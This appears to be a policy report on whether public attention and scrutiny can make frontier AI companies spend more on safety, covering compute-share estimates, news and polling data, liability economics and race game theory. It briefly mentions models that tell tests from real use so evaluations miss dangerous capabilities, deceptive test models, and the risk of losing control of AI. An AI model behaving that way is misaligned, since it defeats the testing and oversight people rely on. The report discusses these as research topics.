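# Can public scrutiny push AI companies to invest more in safety?

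## What does an AI company spend on safety?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems and decide how much effort to put into preventing harm from them. Would more public attention to safety lead these companies to increase that effort?

In this report, *capability* means what an AI system can do, as shown in tests, demonstrations or ordinary use. *Safety investment* is whatever a company gives up to lower the risk of harm from its products: staff, computing power, money, time before release, or sales it could have made. Delaying a profitable product by a month therefore counts, but a speech about safety hardly does, because the company gives up almost nothing to make it. *Public attention* is how much the press, users and politicians notice and discuss a subject, whether or not anyone checks the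 claims made about it. *Scrutiny* is attention that includes checking claims against evidence and comparing companies with one another. *Demand for safety* is the willingness of customers, staff, investors or voters to reward safer companies or penalise less safe ones.

Public attention to AI companies' safety spending often comes without scrutiny. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its research computing power during one week in July, and it gave a companion figure of 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, described the 12% as safety's share of the research that AI systems themselves carry out. Five weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* described it as the share of research computing power used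 by AI-driven research. Someone who read both articles would not know what the 12% measured. Neither outlet checked the numbers against company records or compared them with a rival's.

Nobody appears to have examined an AI company's safety budget the way METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) considered the findings significant because most details about the technology and its risks had come from the companies themselves. However, Anthropic had the right to redact, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted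 most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

### Ways to count it

Headcount is the most intuitive measure, but outsiders rarely have staff lists, so some have counted publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a Google language model to judge how likely the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers were to concern safety, capabilities or something else, and traced the safety share over time. The researchers advised readers to discount the gap between DeepMind and the other two, because DeepMind's papers were listed in an index while the other companies' posts appeared on their front pages. More seriously, a company has good commercial reasons to publish its safety research and keep its best capability methods secret, so the safety share of its publications could rise while the safety share of its staff fell. Even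 an accurate headcount would not show whether safety staff get the computing power they ask for or whether anyone acts on their findings.

AI companies' accounts are not organized to show what they spend on safety. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, sorts the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. Safety has no category of its own, and the group could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

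The remaining measure is computing power, which the industry calls compute. The *safety compute share* is the part of a company's research compute that goes to safety work. It is arguably a good measure of what a company gives up for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leading AI company, starts from the observation that serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer all compete for the same chips. It quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and notes the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Under those conditions, every hour of chip time that goes to safety is an hour Anthropic could have sold or used to build a stronger model. Compute is also relatively easy to audit. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research,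 in a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

But plenty of safety work needs few chips. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' activity each week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. The reviewers' time is a safety investment that uses very little compute. The share of compute devoted to safety also doesn't show when that compute is used. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later danger, so compute does more good early than late, and two companies with identical shares could get quite different amounts of protection.

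A company also gives something up when it delays a release for safety, especially in a race with competitors. But outsiders seldom know when a company meant to release a model or why it waited. A launch may slip from January to March because of safety tests, a shortage of chips, or a model that isn't yet good enough to sell. A public call for delay also doesn't show that a company is delaying. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models. METR researchers were inside Anthropic at the time. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Chan and Huamani reported. Amodei had asked companies to slow down together, so this doesn't strictly conflict with his essay, but it would have been wrong to take the essay as evidence of delay.

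Sales that a company refuses for safety reasons are the hardest safety cost to identify. They don't appear in its financial records, and the company may have had other motives, such as legal risk or a shortage of capacity. Usually the only evidence is the company's own statement of what it gave up.

### Where safety work ends

All of these measures depend on a difficult judgment about what counts as safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something harmful that nobody wanted, but it also makes the model much easier to sell. If such training counts as safety work, AI companies already spend heavily on safety, but if it doesn't, they may appear to spend little.

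The most careful attempts to separate safety research from capability research come from people who want to slow, or "pace", AI development by limiting the compute that goes into capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also favor a broad definition. They would rather label harmless work as capability research than miss work that is capability research, but they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. They acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track exactly which work improves capability.

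This rule is sensible for enforcing a cap, since a capped company would have a strong incentive to relabel capability work as safety work. But it is a poor measure of safety effort. Because it counts all dual-purpose work as capability and ignores work that uses few chips, it will understate what a company does for safety, perhaps badly.

The same use of compute can produce very different figures for safety, depending on what counts as safety work. In a sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen made up for illustration, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for research with little or no effect on capability, and 4% for classifiers, programs that watch for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If the second category is all safety research, safety takes 4% of the company's compute, or about 6% of its research compute. Counting the classifiers as well raises safety's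 share of all compute to 8%. If an eighth of the capability research also serves safety, including it raises the share to 16%.

### Anthropic's 6%

The main public figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety research during 13–20 July 2026. The estimate appears in its analysis of 17 September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic also proposed measuring how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the actions of AI agents are overseen, and where compute goes. The stated aim was to let the public, outside bodies and governments see more of what happens inside AI companies.

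That percentage is a share of research and development compute only, which excludes compute used to serve paying customers. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's safety total leaves out work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company therefore calls the estimate conservative. It adds that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure its whole safety effort.

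These points are fair, but they all suggest that the true figure is higher. There are also reasons for caution that don't favour the company. Anthropic designed the categories and sorted its own work into them. The estimate covers about a week, so a single large training run that started or finished around then could have shifted the share noticeably. Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures. Until they report, the 6% is best read as a rough and probably honest self-assessment.

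In dollars, the 6% share of research compute from the July week would come to about $400 million over a quarter, or 4% of all Anthropic's compute spending, if research took about two-thirds of that spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which includes that week. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The $400 million is only a rough estimate, because it applies one week's share to a whole quarter and treats all infrastructure as compute.

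Anthropic spends hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter on safety research, which is a lot of money but a small part of its total spending, and well below what some scientists have asked for. Bengio and colleagues, whose 2024 proposal Gan cites, wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is a share of compute rather than budget, and it uses a narrow definition of safety, so the gap is smaller than the two figures suggest, though only a very broad definition would close it.

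The growth rate in You's title matters for judging whether public pressure works. If compute spending quadruples in a year and research keeps its portion of it, a steady 6% share for safety means four times as many dollars. A company could halve that share and still truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety spending. Any claim that a company "spends more" on safety should therefore give both the share and the dollar amount.

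OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published anything comparable. The closest is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had then secured, which does not show how much the company actually used. So nobody can say whether 6% is high or low for the industry, or make the comparisons between companies that scrutiny requires.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and for outside auditors to verify the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, published through a channel where false statements are punished. They still expect companies to game the categories. Both proposals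 aim to slow AI development, but the reports would also let the public compare the share of compute used for safety research between companies and from month to month.

### How the public can reach a company

Customers can switch chatbots. Business buyers can write safety conditions into their contracts or decline to sign. Investors can pay less for shares of a company they think reckless. For that reason, the Center for AI Safety chose the weeks just before Anthropic's planned share sale to announce that it had signed a public statement against the company's safety branding (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). Staff can resign or speak out. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Courts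 can make a company pay for harm it has caused. Lawmakers can require companies to publish their safety rules, as California did with SB 53, and can also set the rules themselves.

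## Do people attend to what AI can do more than to whether it is safe?

Customers, staff, investors and lawmakers can only reward the safer company if they notice safety. The dangers of AI get plenty of attention, and got more in 2026, but the work companies do to reduce those dangers gets very little. The common complaint that everyone watches what AI can do and hardly anyone asks whether it is safe is therefore about half right. News coverage does lean towards the benefits of AI, and companies publish their capability results in a form that is much easier to compare than their safety results.

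### What the news covers

The newest large analysis of AI news coverage is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises companies on their reputations. It covers 6,006 articles that 500 leading news outlets published in the first half of 2026. Opportunities made up 67% of the mentions of either opportunities or risks, down from 72% in 2025.

Neither category quite matches the complaint. A story about a bank that saves money with chatbots counts as an opportunity, though it may contain nothing about what the newest models can do. The most common source of distrust in the coverage was job losses, at 20%, which more spending on safety research would not necessarily prevent. The danger that AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons accounted for 1%.

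For *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), the Danish journalists Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg read 1,189 articles from 2025 and kept the 498 that really linked AI to a Danish company. They sorted the articles by hand, judging the tone from the headline and subheading, and rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Company strategy and the development of the technology took up more than half of the coverage. However, a focus on business would be expected because they had searched for articles about AI in companies.

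North American news is more cautionary about AI than news elsewhere, but this seems largely to reflect a negative tone that isn't specific to AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each article and summarize it in a few keywords. North American articles carried a cautionary moral more often than articles from elsewhere, by 15 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points after adjusting for tone. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that their search had caught but that were mainly about something else. About 41% of the North American articles in that group were negative, compared with 33% of the North American articles about AI.

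Coverage also depends on who gets to speak. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a Reuters Institute study of eight months of reporting in six British outlets well before ChatGPT, found that nearly 60% of articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three major US dailies, found a more cautious tone, but coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Developers and vendors still provide much of the commentary. Among the main groups of commentators in Sanchis's sample, chief executives made up 30% of the voices, other senior executives 25% and academics 14%.

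Reports of harm from AI have grown quickly, but not as a share of all news about AI. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of harm and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 a year earlier. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a larger automated count drawn from the news, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the OECD's data, described the share as stable.

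### What companies publish

When a company releases a model, it also publishes test results, and reporters and customers tend to start from those. The clearest count of these results is in the responsible-AI chapter of Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count covers seven leading models and 18 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can give to any model. Nine are well-known capability benchmarks, and nine measure safety and related qualities such as fairness and factual accuracy. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and 5 of the 63 possible safety results.

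Those numbers measure how much safety information an outsider can compare, which may be far less than the companies produce. Stanford HAI points out that the companies run internal safety evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely report the results on a shared set of tests. A system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, could contain a hundred pages on safety and add nothing to the count if the company designed every test itself. A developer might also skip an old benchmark because it has built a harder one.

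Even so, a buyer can look up which of two models is better at coding, but usually can't look up which is safer. The best-known independent scoreboards, including Artificial Analysis and Arena, mostly rank models on reasoning, coding and mathematics, according to Stanford HAI.

The companies look better in a count of research papers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. When they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

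However, the companies' safety papers concentrate on alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and testing before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use a product, such as bad medical or financial advice, misinformation, manipulation and invented facts. Only 4% of all the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' matched. They found 8 corporate and 53 academic papers on misinformation, and 6 corporate papers on how models influence behavior. None of those 6 was about addiction or users who form relationships with a chatbot.

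A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, and the researchers left system cards out of their data. But their explanation is plausible. A company that studies how its own chatbot harms people gathers evidence that someone could use against it in court, and outsiders don't have the usage records needed to study this themselves. If the explanation is right, some of the least-studied risks are ones that ordinary users are likely to face.

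### Why capability is easier to check

Companies could publish more comparable safety results than they do, but some of the gap exists because safety is harder to prove than capability. A company can show that a model can solve a problem with one success, but to show that the model won't help anyone build a weapon, it would have to know about every conversation anyone will ever have with the model, and a single failure would prove it wrong.

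Testing gives only limited assurance that a model is safe. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.997^1,000 is roughly 0.05. So the result cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. For a chatbot that handles a million such requests a day, that could mean almost 3,000 failures daily.

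Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers look for requests the testers missed. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary conditions on AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark, but every model did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. There is also less agreement about what to measure, since a fairness test that suits a hiring tool may be useless in a hospital.

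Unsafe behavior is as easy to demonstrate as capability, because one transcript is enough. Failures therefore make the news much more easily than safety work does. A reporter can show readers a chatbot praising Hitler, as xAI's Grok did in July 2025, but has nothing comparable to show when a safety team prevents such behavior.

How far outsiders can check a claim also depends on what the company publishes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A mathematician who doubts one of these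 proofs can read it or run the code without OpenAI's permission or any knowledge of how it trained the model.

Safety claims only rarely come with records like these. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software, and the company keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the software's maintainers had heard about, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

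This check was useful because finding a flaw shows what a model can do, but the public is safer only once someone repairs it. The low figure is not simply Anthropic's failure, since the company doesn't control how fast maintainers work, and a ledger can lag behind the repairs. VulnCheck could make its criticism because Anthropic had published the records. Nobody outside the company can yet check its estimate that safety takes 6% of its research computing power in the same way.

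### What people tell pollsters

Americans say they are worried about AI, and they use it more every year. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone survey of 1,397 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Asked "How concerned are you about AI", 38% answered "very concerned" and 42% "somewhat concerned". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a May survey of 3,270 adults, conducted with Bentley University. Only 9% thought AI does more good than harm, and 52% thought it does equal amounts of each.

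Pew Research Center asked people in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) whether they ever use chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew also found that 21% of US workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024, and that far more workers are worried than hopeful.

| What US adults said | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They ever use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center) | a third (2024) | about half |
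| They have used AI to research a topic (Quinnipiac University) | 37% (2025) | 51% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (2025) | 55% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| They trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University) | 69% (2025) | 74% |

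Trust fell only slightly among adults as a whole, but among those aged 18 to 29 it fell from 30% to 20% in a year. The fall may also be partly specific to the United States. Sanchis reports that when CARMA asked 6,300 people in 19 countries which feeling about AI was strongest, the share who chose trust rose from 28% to 33%. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other.

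People who distrust AI and use it anyway may still care about safety, because a person can distrust a chatbot and still find it handy when a mistake would do little harm. Quinnipiac University found that half of Americans had used AI to look into something they were curious about, but only 20% had used it for medical advice. Much of the worry also concerns things that no customer can avoid. In the Gallup survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, which customers can't prevent by switching chatbots.

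The 80% who are concerned will not necessarily demand safer products. People can tell a pollster they are concerned without giving anything up, but a customer who picks the safer model may have to accept a slower or more expensive one, and a voter who cares about AI may have to back a candidate whose tax policy they dislike. None of the questions above involved a trade-off of that kind. Questions about specific remedies come a little closer. In research with SCSP, a technology policy group, Gallup found majorities in favor of government regulation and independent expert testing. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree to those either, so the polls are better evidence of how many people might be persuaded to demand safety than of how many already do.

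### Attention to danger is not scrutiny of safety work

By 2026 people were no longer ignoring the dangers of AI. In Sanchis's data the negative share of coverage rose from 13% in 2025 to 28% in the first half of 2026, while the positive share fell from 57% to 47%. Cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons all got more attention. The data end in June, before the AI companies issued their own warnings in September, and the negative share has probably risen since.

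Coverage of Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety, also grew. In 2025 it received 4% of the news coverage of AI companies, against 22% for OpenAI, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it received 17%, the second-largest share. Sanchis attributes the increase to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Anthropic had been talking about safety for years, but its coverage grew when reporters had a conflict to write about.

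Critics of the industry argue that companies talk about danger because warning of a model's power is also a way to boast about it, which may well impress investors. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the sellers' inflated claims about a technology and turns them into warnings. Project Glasswing is an obvious target for these critics, because when a company says its coding model is too good at hacking for general release, that is also strong advertising for the model.

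The charge is hard to refute, because an announcement can be sincere and also good for business. But a warning that helps sales can still be true, and METR did find that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than a year earlier. Safety talk also looks like a poor marketing strategy if it brought the company 4% of the coverage in 2025. The critics have a stronger case about what the audience learns. Someone who reads that a new model can break into banks learns what the model can do but not what the company did to prevent a break-in. Strauss and colleagues have a related worry about research. They think a focus on catastrophes that a powerful model might cause has drawn effort away from the harm that existing products do.

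The same gap appears in the news. Sanchis sorted coverage of AI governance by topic and found that safety research made up 3% of it in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, even as the tone of AI news became more negative. Ethics took 32% and regulation 22%. Audits and testing rose from 6% to 17%, and stories about safety commitments were often about whether the leading developers were keeping them. This scrutiny has grown, but most of it concerns promises and failures, which outsiders can see. An AI company that followed its press coverage in 2026 would have had good reason to avoid an embarrassing incident, but much less reason to fund research that hardly anyone would notice.

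## How could demand for safety change what a company spends?

Safety work that the public never notices can still pay for itself if it prevents a later loss. Unsafe products can cost a company money when buyers avoid them, courts award damages to the people they hurt, or regulators impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined whether these pressures are strong enough to make AI companies careful. They concluded that AI companies have the same reasons to be careful as makers of other products, but that these reasons appear to be weaker for AI companies, and that competition to be first could weaken them further.

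The market part of the argument is that if buyers know how dangerous each product is and prefer the safer ones, they will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse to buy it. A company that expects to be selling to the same people in ten years will then protect its reputation. Evidence from other industries can show whether buyers behave this way, but buyers can't do so unless they know which product is safer.

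Most buyers of AI don't know how safe it is. Askell and colleagues compare them to people who would have to judge the safety of aviation software for themselves. Buyers could switch after a product fails, but by then somebody has been hurt, and switching is useless against an irreversible disaster. The company may not know either, and if it wrongly believes its model is safe, it will spend too little on safety without any bad intentions. This problem has probably got worse since 2019. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

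Liability and regulation are supposed to help where buyers can't, but it is hard to hold one company liable for a diffuse harm such as the loss of trust in what people read online. Regulators need to understand the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of what companies did to manage these risks was still voluntary in early 2026. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework (a document on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models) in 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into law.

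### A $100 million decision

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $100 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The measure is plainly worth it for society. But only $80 million of the harm would fall on customers. The other $320 million is *outside harm*, which falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. (Economists call it a negative externality.)

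Suppose a safety measure costs a company $100 million. Customers who understand the danger perfectly and care only about themselves would pay at most $80 million extra for the safer product. The company would lose $20 million, so it doesn't invest. Now suppose the law makes the company bear a quarter of the harm to people other than its customers, through damages or fines. The measure then saves the company another $80 million, bringing its return to $160 million, so it invests.

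The law could be much milder than that and still work. If customers are fully informed, the company breaks even once it bears 6.25% of the outside harm, because that supplies the missing $20 million. If customers notice only half of the danger to themselves, they will pay $40 million, and the company must bear 18.75% of the outside harm. If they notice none of it, the company must bear 31.25%. Better public information therefore reduces the share of the harm that the law must make the company bear. But as long as customers care only about themselves, information alone cannot raise what they will pay above $80 million.

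Many people also care about others. If 10 million customers would each pay $2 more to protect strangers, that would close the gap. That may well not happen, since each customer's $2 makes almost no difference to the company's decision and it is tempting to let others pay. Employees may have more leverage. If a few dozen researchers who are hard to replace would leave over the decision, their departure could easily cost the company more than $20 million. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit so that they can study a bad case. They find the assumption implausible, and they worry that treating companies as purely greedy could help make them so.

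Liability works worst for the biggest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the $320 million of outside harm comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $3.2 trillion catastrophe, and the company could pay at most $100 billion before it went bankrupt. Even if the law held it liable for everything, its expected bill would be only $10 million. Adding the $80 million from customers brings the total to $90 million, and the company still declines. For risks like this, a rule that applies before the accident has a clear advantage over a lawsuit afterwards.

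### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Customers have selfish reasons to want some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that calculates correctly, resists hackers and keeps client records private, because failures hurt the bank itself. Demand for reliability, security and privacy can therefore grow without a public campaign, provided buyers can tell good products from bad ones.

Customers have less reason to pay for safety that protects other people. If a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, and the software is biased, the defendants suffer far more than the court does. Some safeguards even make the product worse for the customer. A model that refuses dangerous questions about viruses will sometimes refuse harmless ones as well, and a biologist might pay for a version without the safeguard. But many measures protect both customers and other people,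 as good brakes protect both drivers and pedestrians. Selfish customers will pay part of the cost of these measures, and other people will benefit without paying.

The companies' published research fits this distinction fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better ways of using human judgments to train models. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for it. Another 13% concerned robustness, or how badly a model can behave when given unusual inputs.

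Research with less obvious appeal to customers was scarce. Delaney and colleagues found one paper that built simple examples of deceptive or otherwise worrying models to test safety techniques on. They found none on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or on limiting the damage from a model inclined to act against its developer's intentions. They also considered how each kind of research would benefit a company's reputation, regulatory compliance and products. On that basis, they expected progress on deceptive test models, interacting systems and designs that are safe from the start to be slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities helped.

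The research didn't match customer demand perfectly, since almost a quarter of the papers tried to explain what happens inside a model, which few customers were asking for. Perhaps the researchers thought this work was important, or it helped the companies recruit. The count also leaves out unpublished research and stops in mid-2024, so it is better evidence of how incentives shaped the early years than of what companies study now.

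### Why two careful companies might race

So far the company has had no competitors. Testing takes time, and a company that spends an extra three months on it may lose customers, talent and data to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or fast, and that the choices are worth the following to a company, in any unit you like:

| | The rival is careful | The rival is fast |
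|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 6 | 2 |
| The company is fast | 8 | 4 |

The company does better by going fast whether its rival is careful (8 rather than 6) or fast (4 rather than 2). The same is true for the rival, so both go fast and get 4, although both could have had 6 by being careful. This is a *collective action problem*, in which all the companies would prefer that all be careful, but each gains by being less careful than the rest. The public may fare worse still, because the numbers in the table leave out most of the outside harm.

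A price war has the same structure, and it benefits customers, so the law generally forbids companies to agree on prices. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation on safety is different. Companies could all meet some minimum standard of care and still compete on everything else, though any arrangement would have to comply with competition law.

Being first is valuable in the drug industry too, yet drug companies don't race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and wary buyers have already made carelessness expensive there. They also concede that AI may not be the kind of race they describe, since companies that enter a market late can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and they often do better. If going fast brought little advantage, the pressure to neglect safety would largely disappear.

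### Penalties and detection

A penalty for going fast changes the company's best choice only if it is greater than 2, because going fast gains the company 2 whatever its rival does. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or the resignation of people the company needs. If it is 3 and always applies, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, the company gets 6 by being careful and 5 by going fast. Against a fast rival, it gets 2 by being careful and 1 by going fast.

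But suppose outsiders spot a fast company only half the time. The expected penalty is then 1.5, and going fast is still the better choice. To change that, outsiders would have to catch more than two-thirds of fast companies or raise the penalty above 4. Public anger that rarely falls on the right company would therefore have very little effect on the decision.

It matters just as much that careful companies escape the penalty. Suppose outsiders penalise 80% of fast companies but also, by mistake, 20% of careful ones. Going fast then raises a company's chance of a penalty by only 60 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.8, so it goes fast. If the public blames every AI company equally, going fast brings no extra penalty, however angry people are. Public attention can therefore grow a great deal without giving any company a reason to be more careful than its rivals, unless scrutiny makes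 the penalty depend on what each company did.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, meaning that each maintains an acceptable level of care, expecting others to do the same.

| Factor | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | The probability that the rival is careful |
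| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | A higher 6 |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rival is fast | A higher 2 |
| Low advantage | A fast company gains little over a careful rival | A lower 8 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are fast | A lower 4 |

In this example, trusting a rival to be careful doesn't by itself give a company a reason to be careful, though discussions of AI races often emphasize trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and going fast is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Going fast is always worth 2 more, even if the company is certain that its rival will be careful.

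Suppose customers would leave a company that cut corners while its rival was careful, reducing that company's payoff from 8 to 5. Trust would then matter, because being careful would be the better choice only if the company thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that its rival would be careful too. Customers can create this incentive only when one company is safer and they can tell which one it is.

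Real companies also make these choices repeatedly, which makes it easier for them to stay careful. Suppose each company stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast for good. A company that goes fast first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. It loses overall if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. This works only if companies quickly notice when a rival stops being careful and have later rounds in which to retaliate. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play once. That worry looks more serious after METR's findings about the pace of progress at Anthropic.

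### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

If customers, courts or regulators persuade a company to use more compute for safety, it has to take that compute from either serving customers or capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to work out which source gives more protection relative to what customers lose.

The model starts with a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. AI can already do all of the company's programming. Over the next 18 months, its AI advances until it outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI during that time. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by Lifland and colleagues, who chose the numbers for illustration, so the model doesn't show that the risk is that high. A regulator then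 tries to lower the risk within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received in those 18 months, and no level of capability may be delayed by more than 12 months, in case a rival overtakes the company.

The model contains no prices, so customers lose services rather than money. Taking the chips from customers gives them less computing power straight away, while taking the chips from capability research makes customers wait longer for better AI models.

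Taking a given amount of compute from capability research reduces the danger by about 25% more than taking it from customers. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new capability arrives, and in the main version of the model this outweighs the extra months of exposure to risky systems. Whether it is worth the delay depends on what happens to the research chips once the 18 months of development are over:

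- If customers can immediately use all of those chips, any delay is costly to them. Taking compute from research then costs customers about 68% more than taking it from them directly. That is too much to pay for 25% more protection, so customers should give up the compute.
- If customers can't use any of the freed chips, taking compute from research costs them about 6% less and still gives 25% more protection. Capability research should then give up compute too.

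The answer changes when customers' share of compute after development ends is 63.5%. Below that, research is the cheaper source.

If customers give up the compute needed, the company can raise the share it uses for safety from 5% to almost 15%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. If it instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and cuts back later, the chance falls to 51%, while customers give up just as much. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

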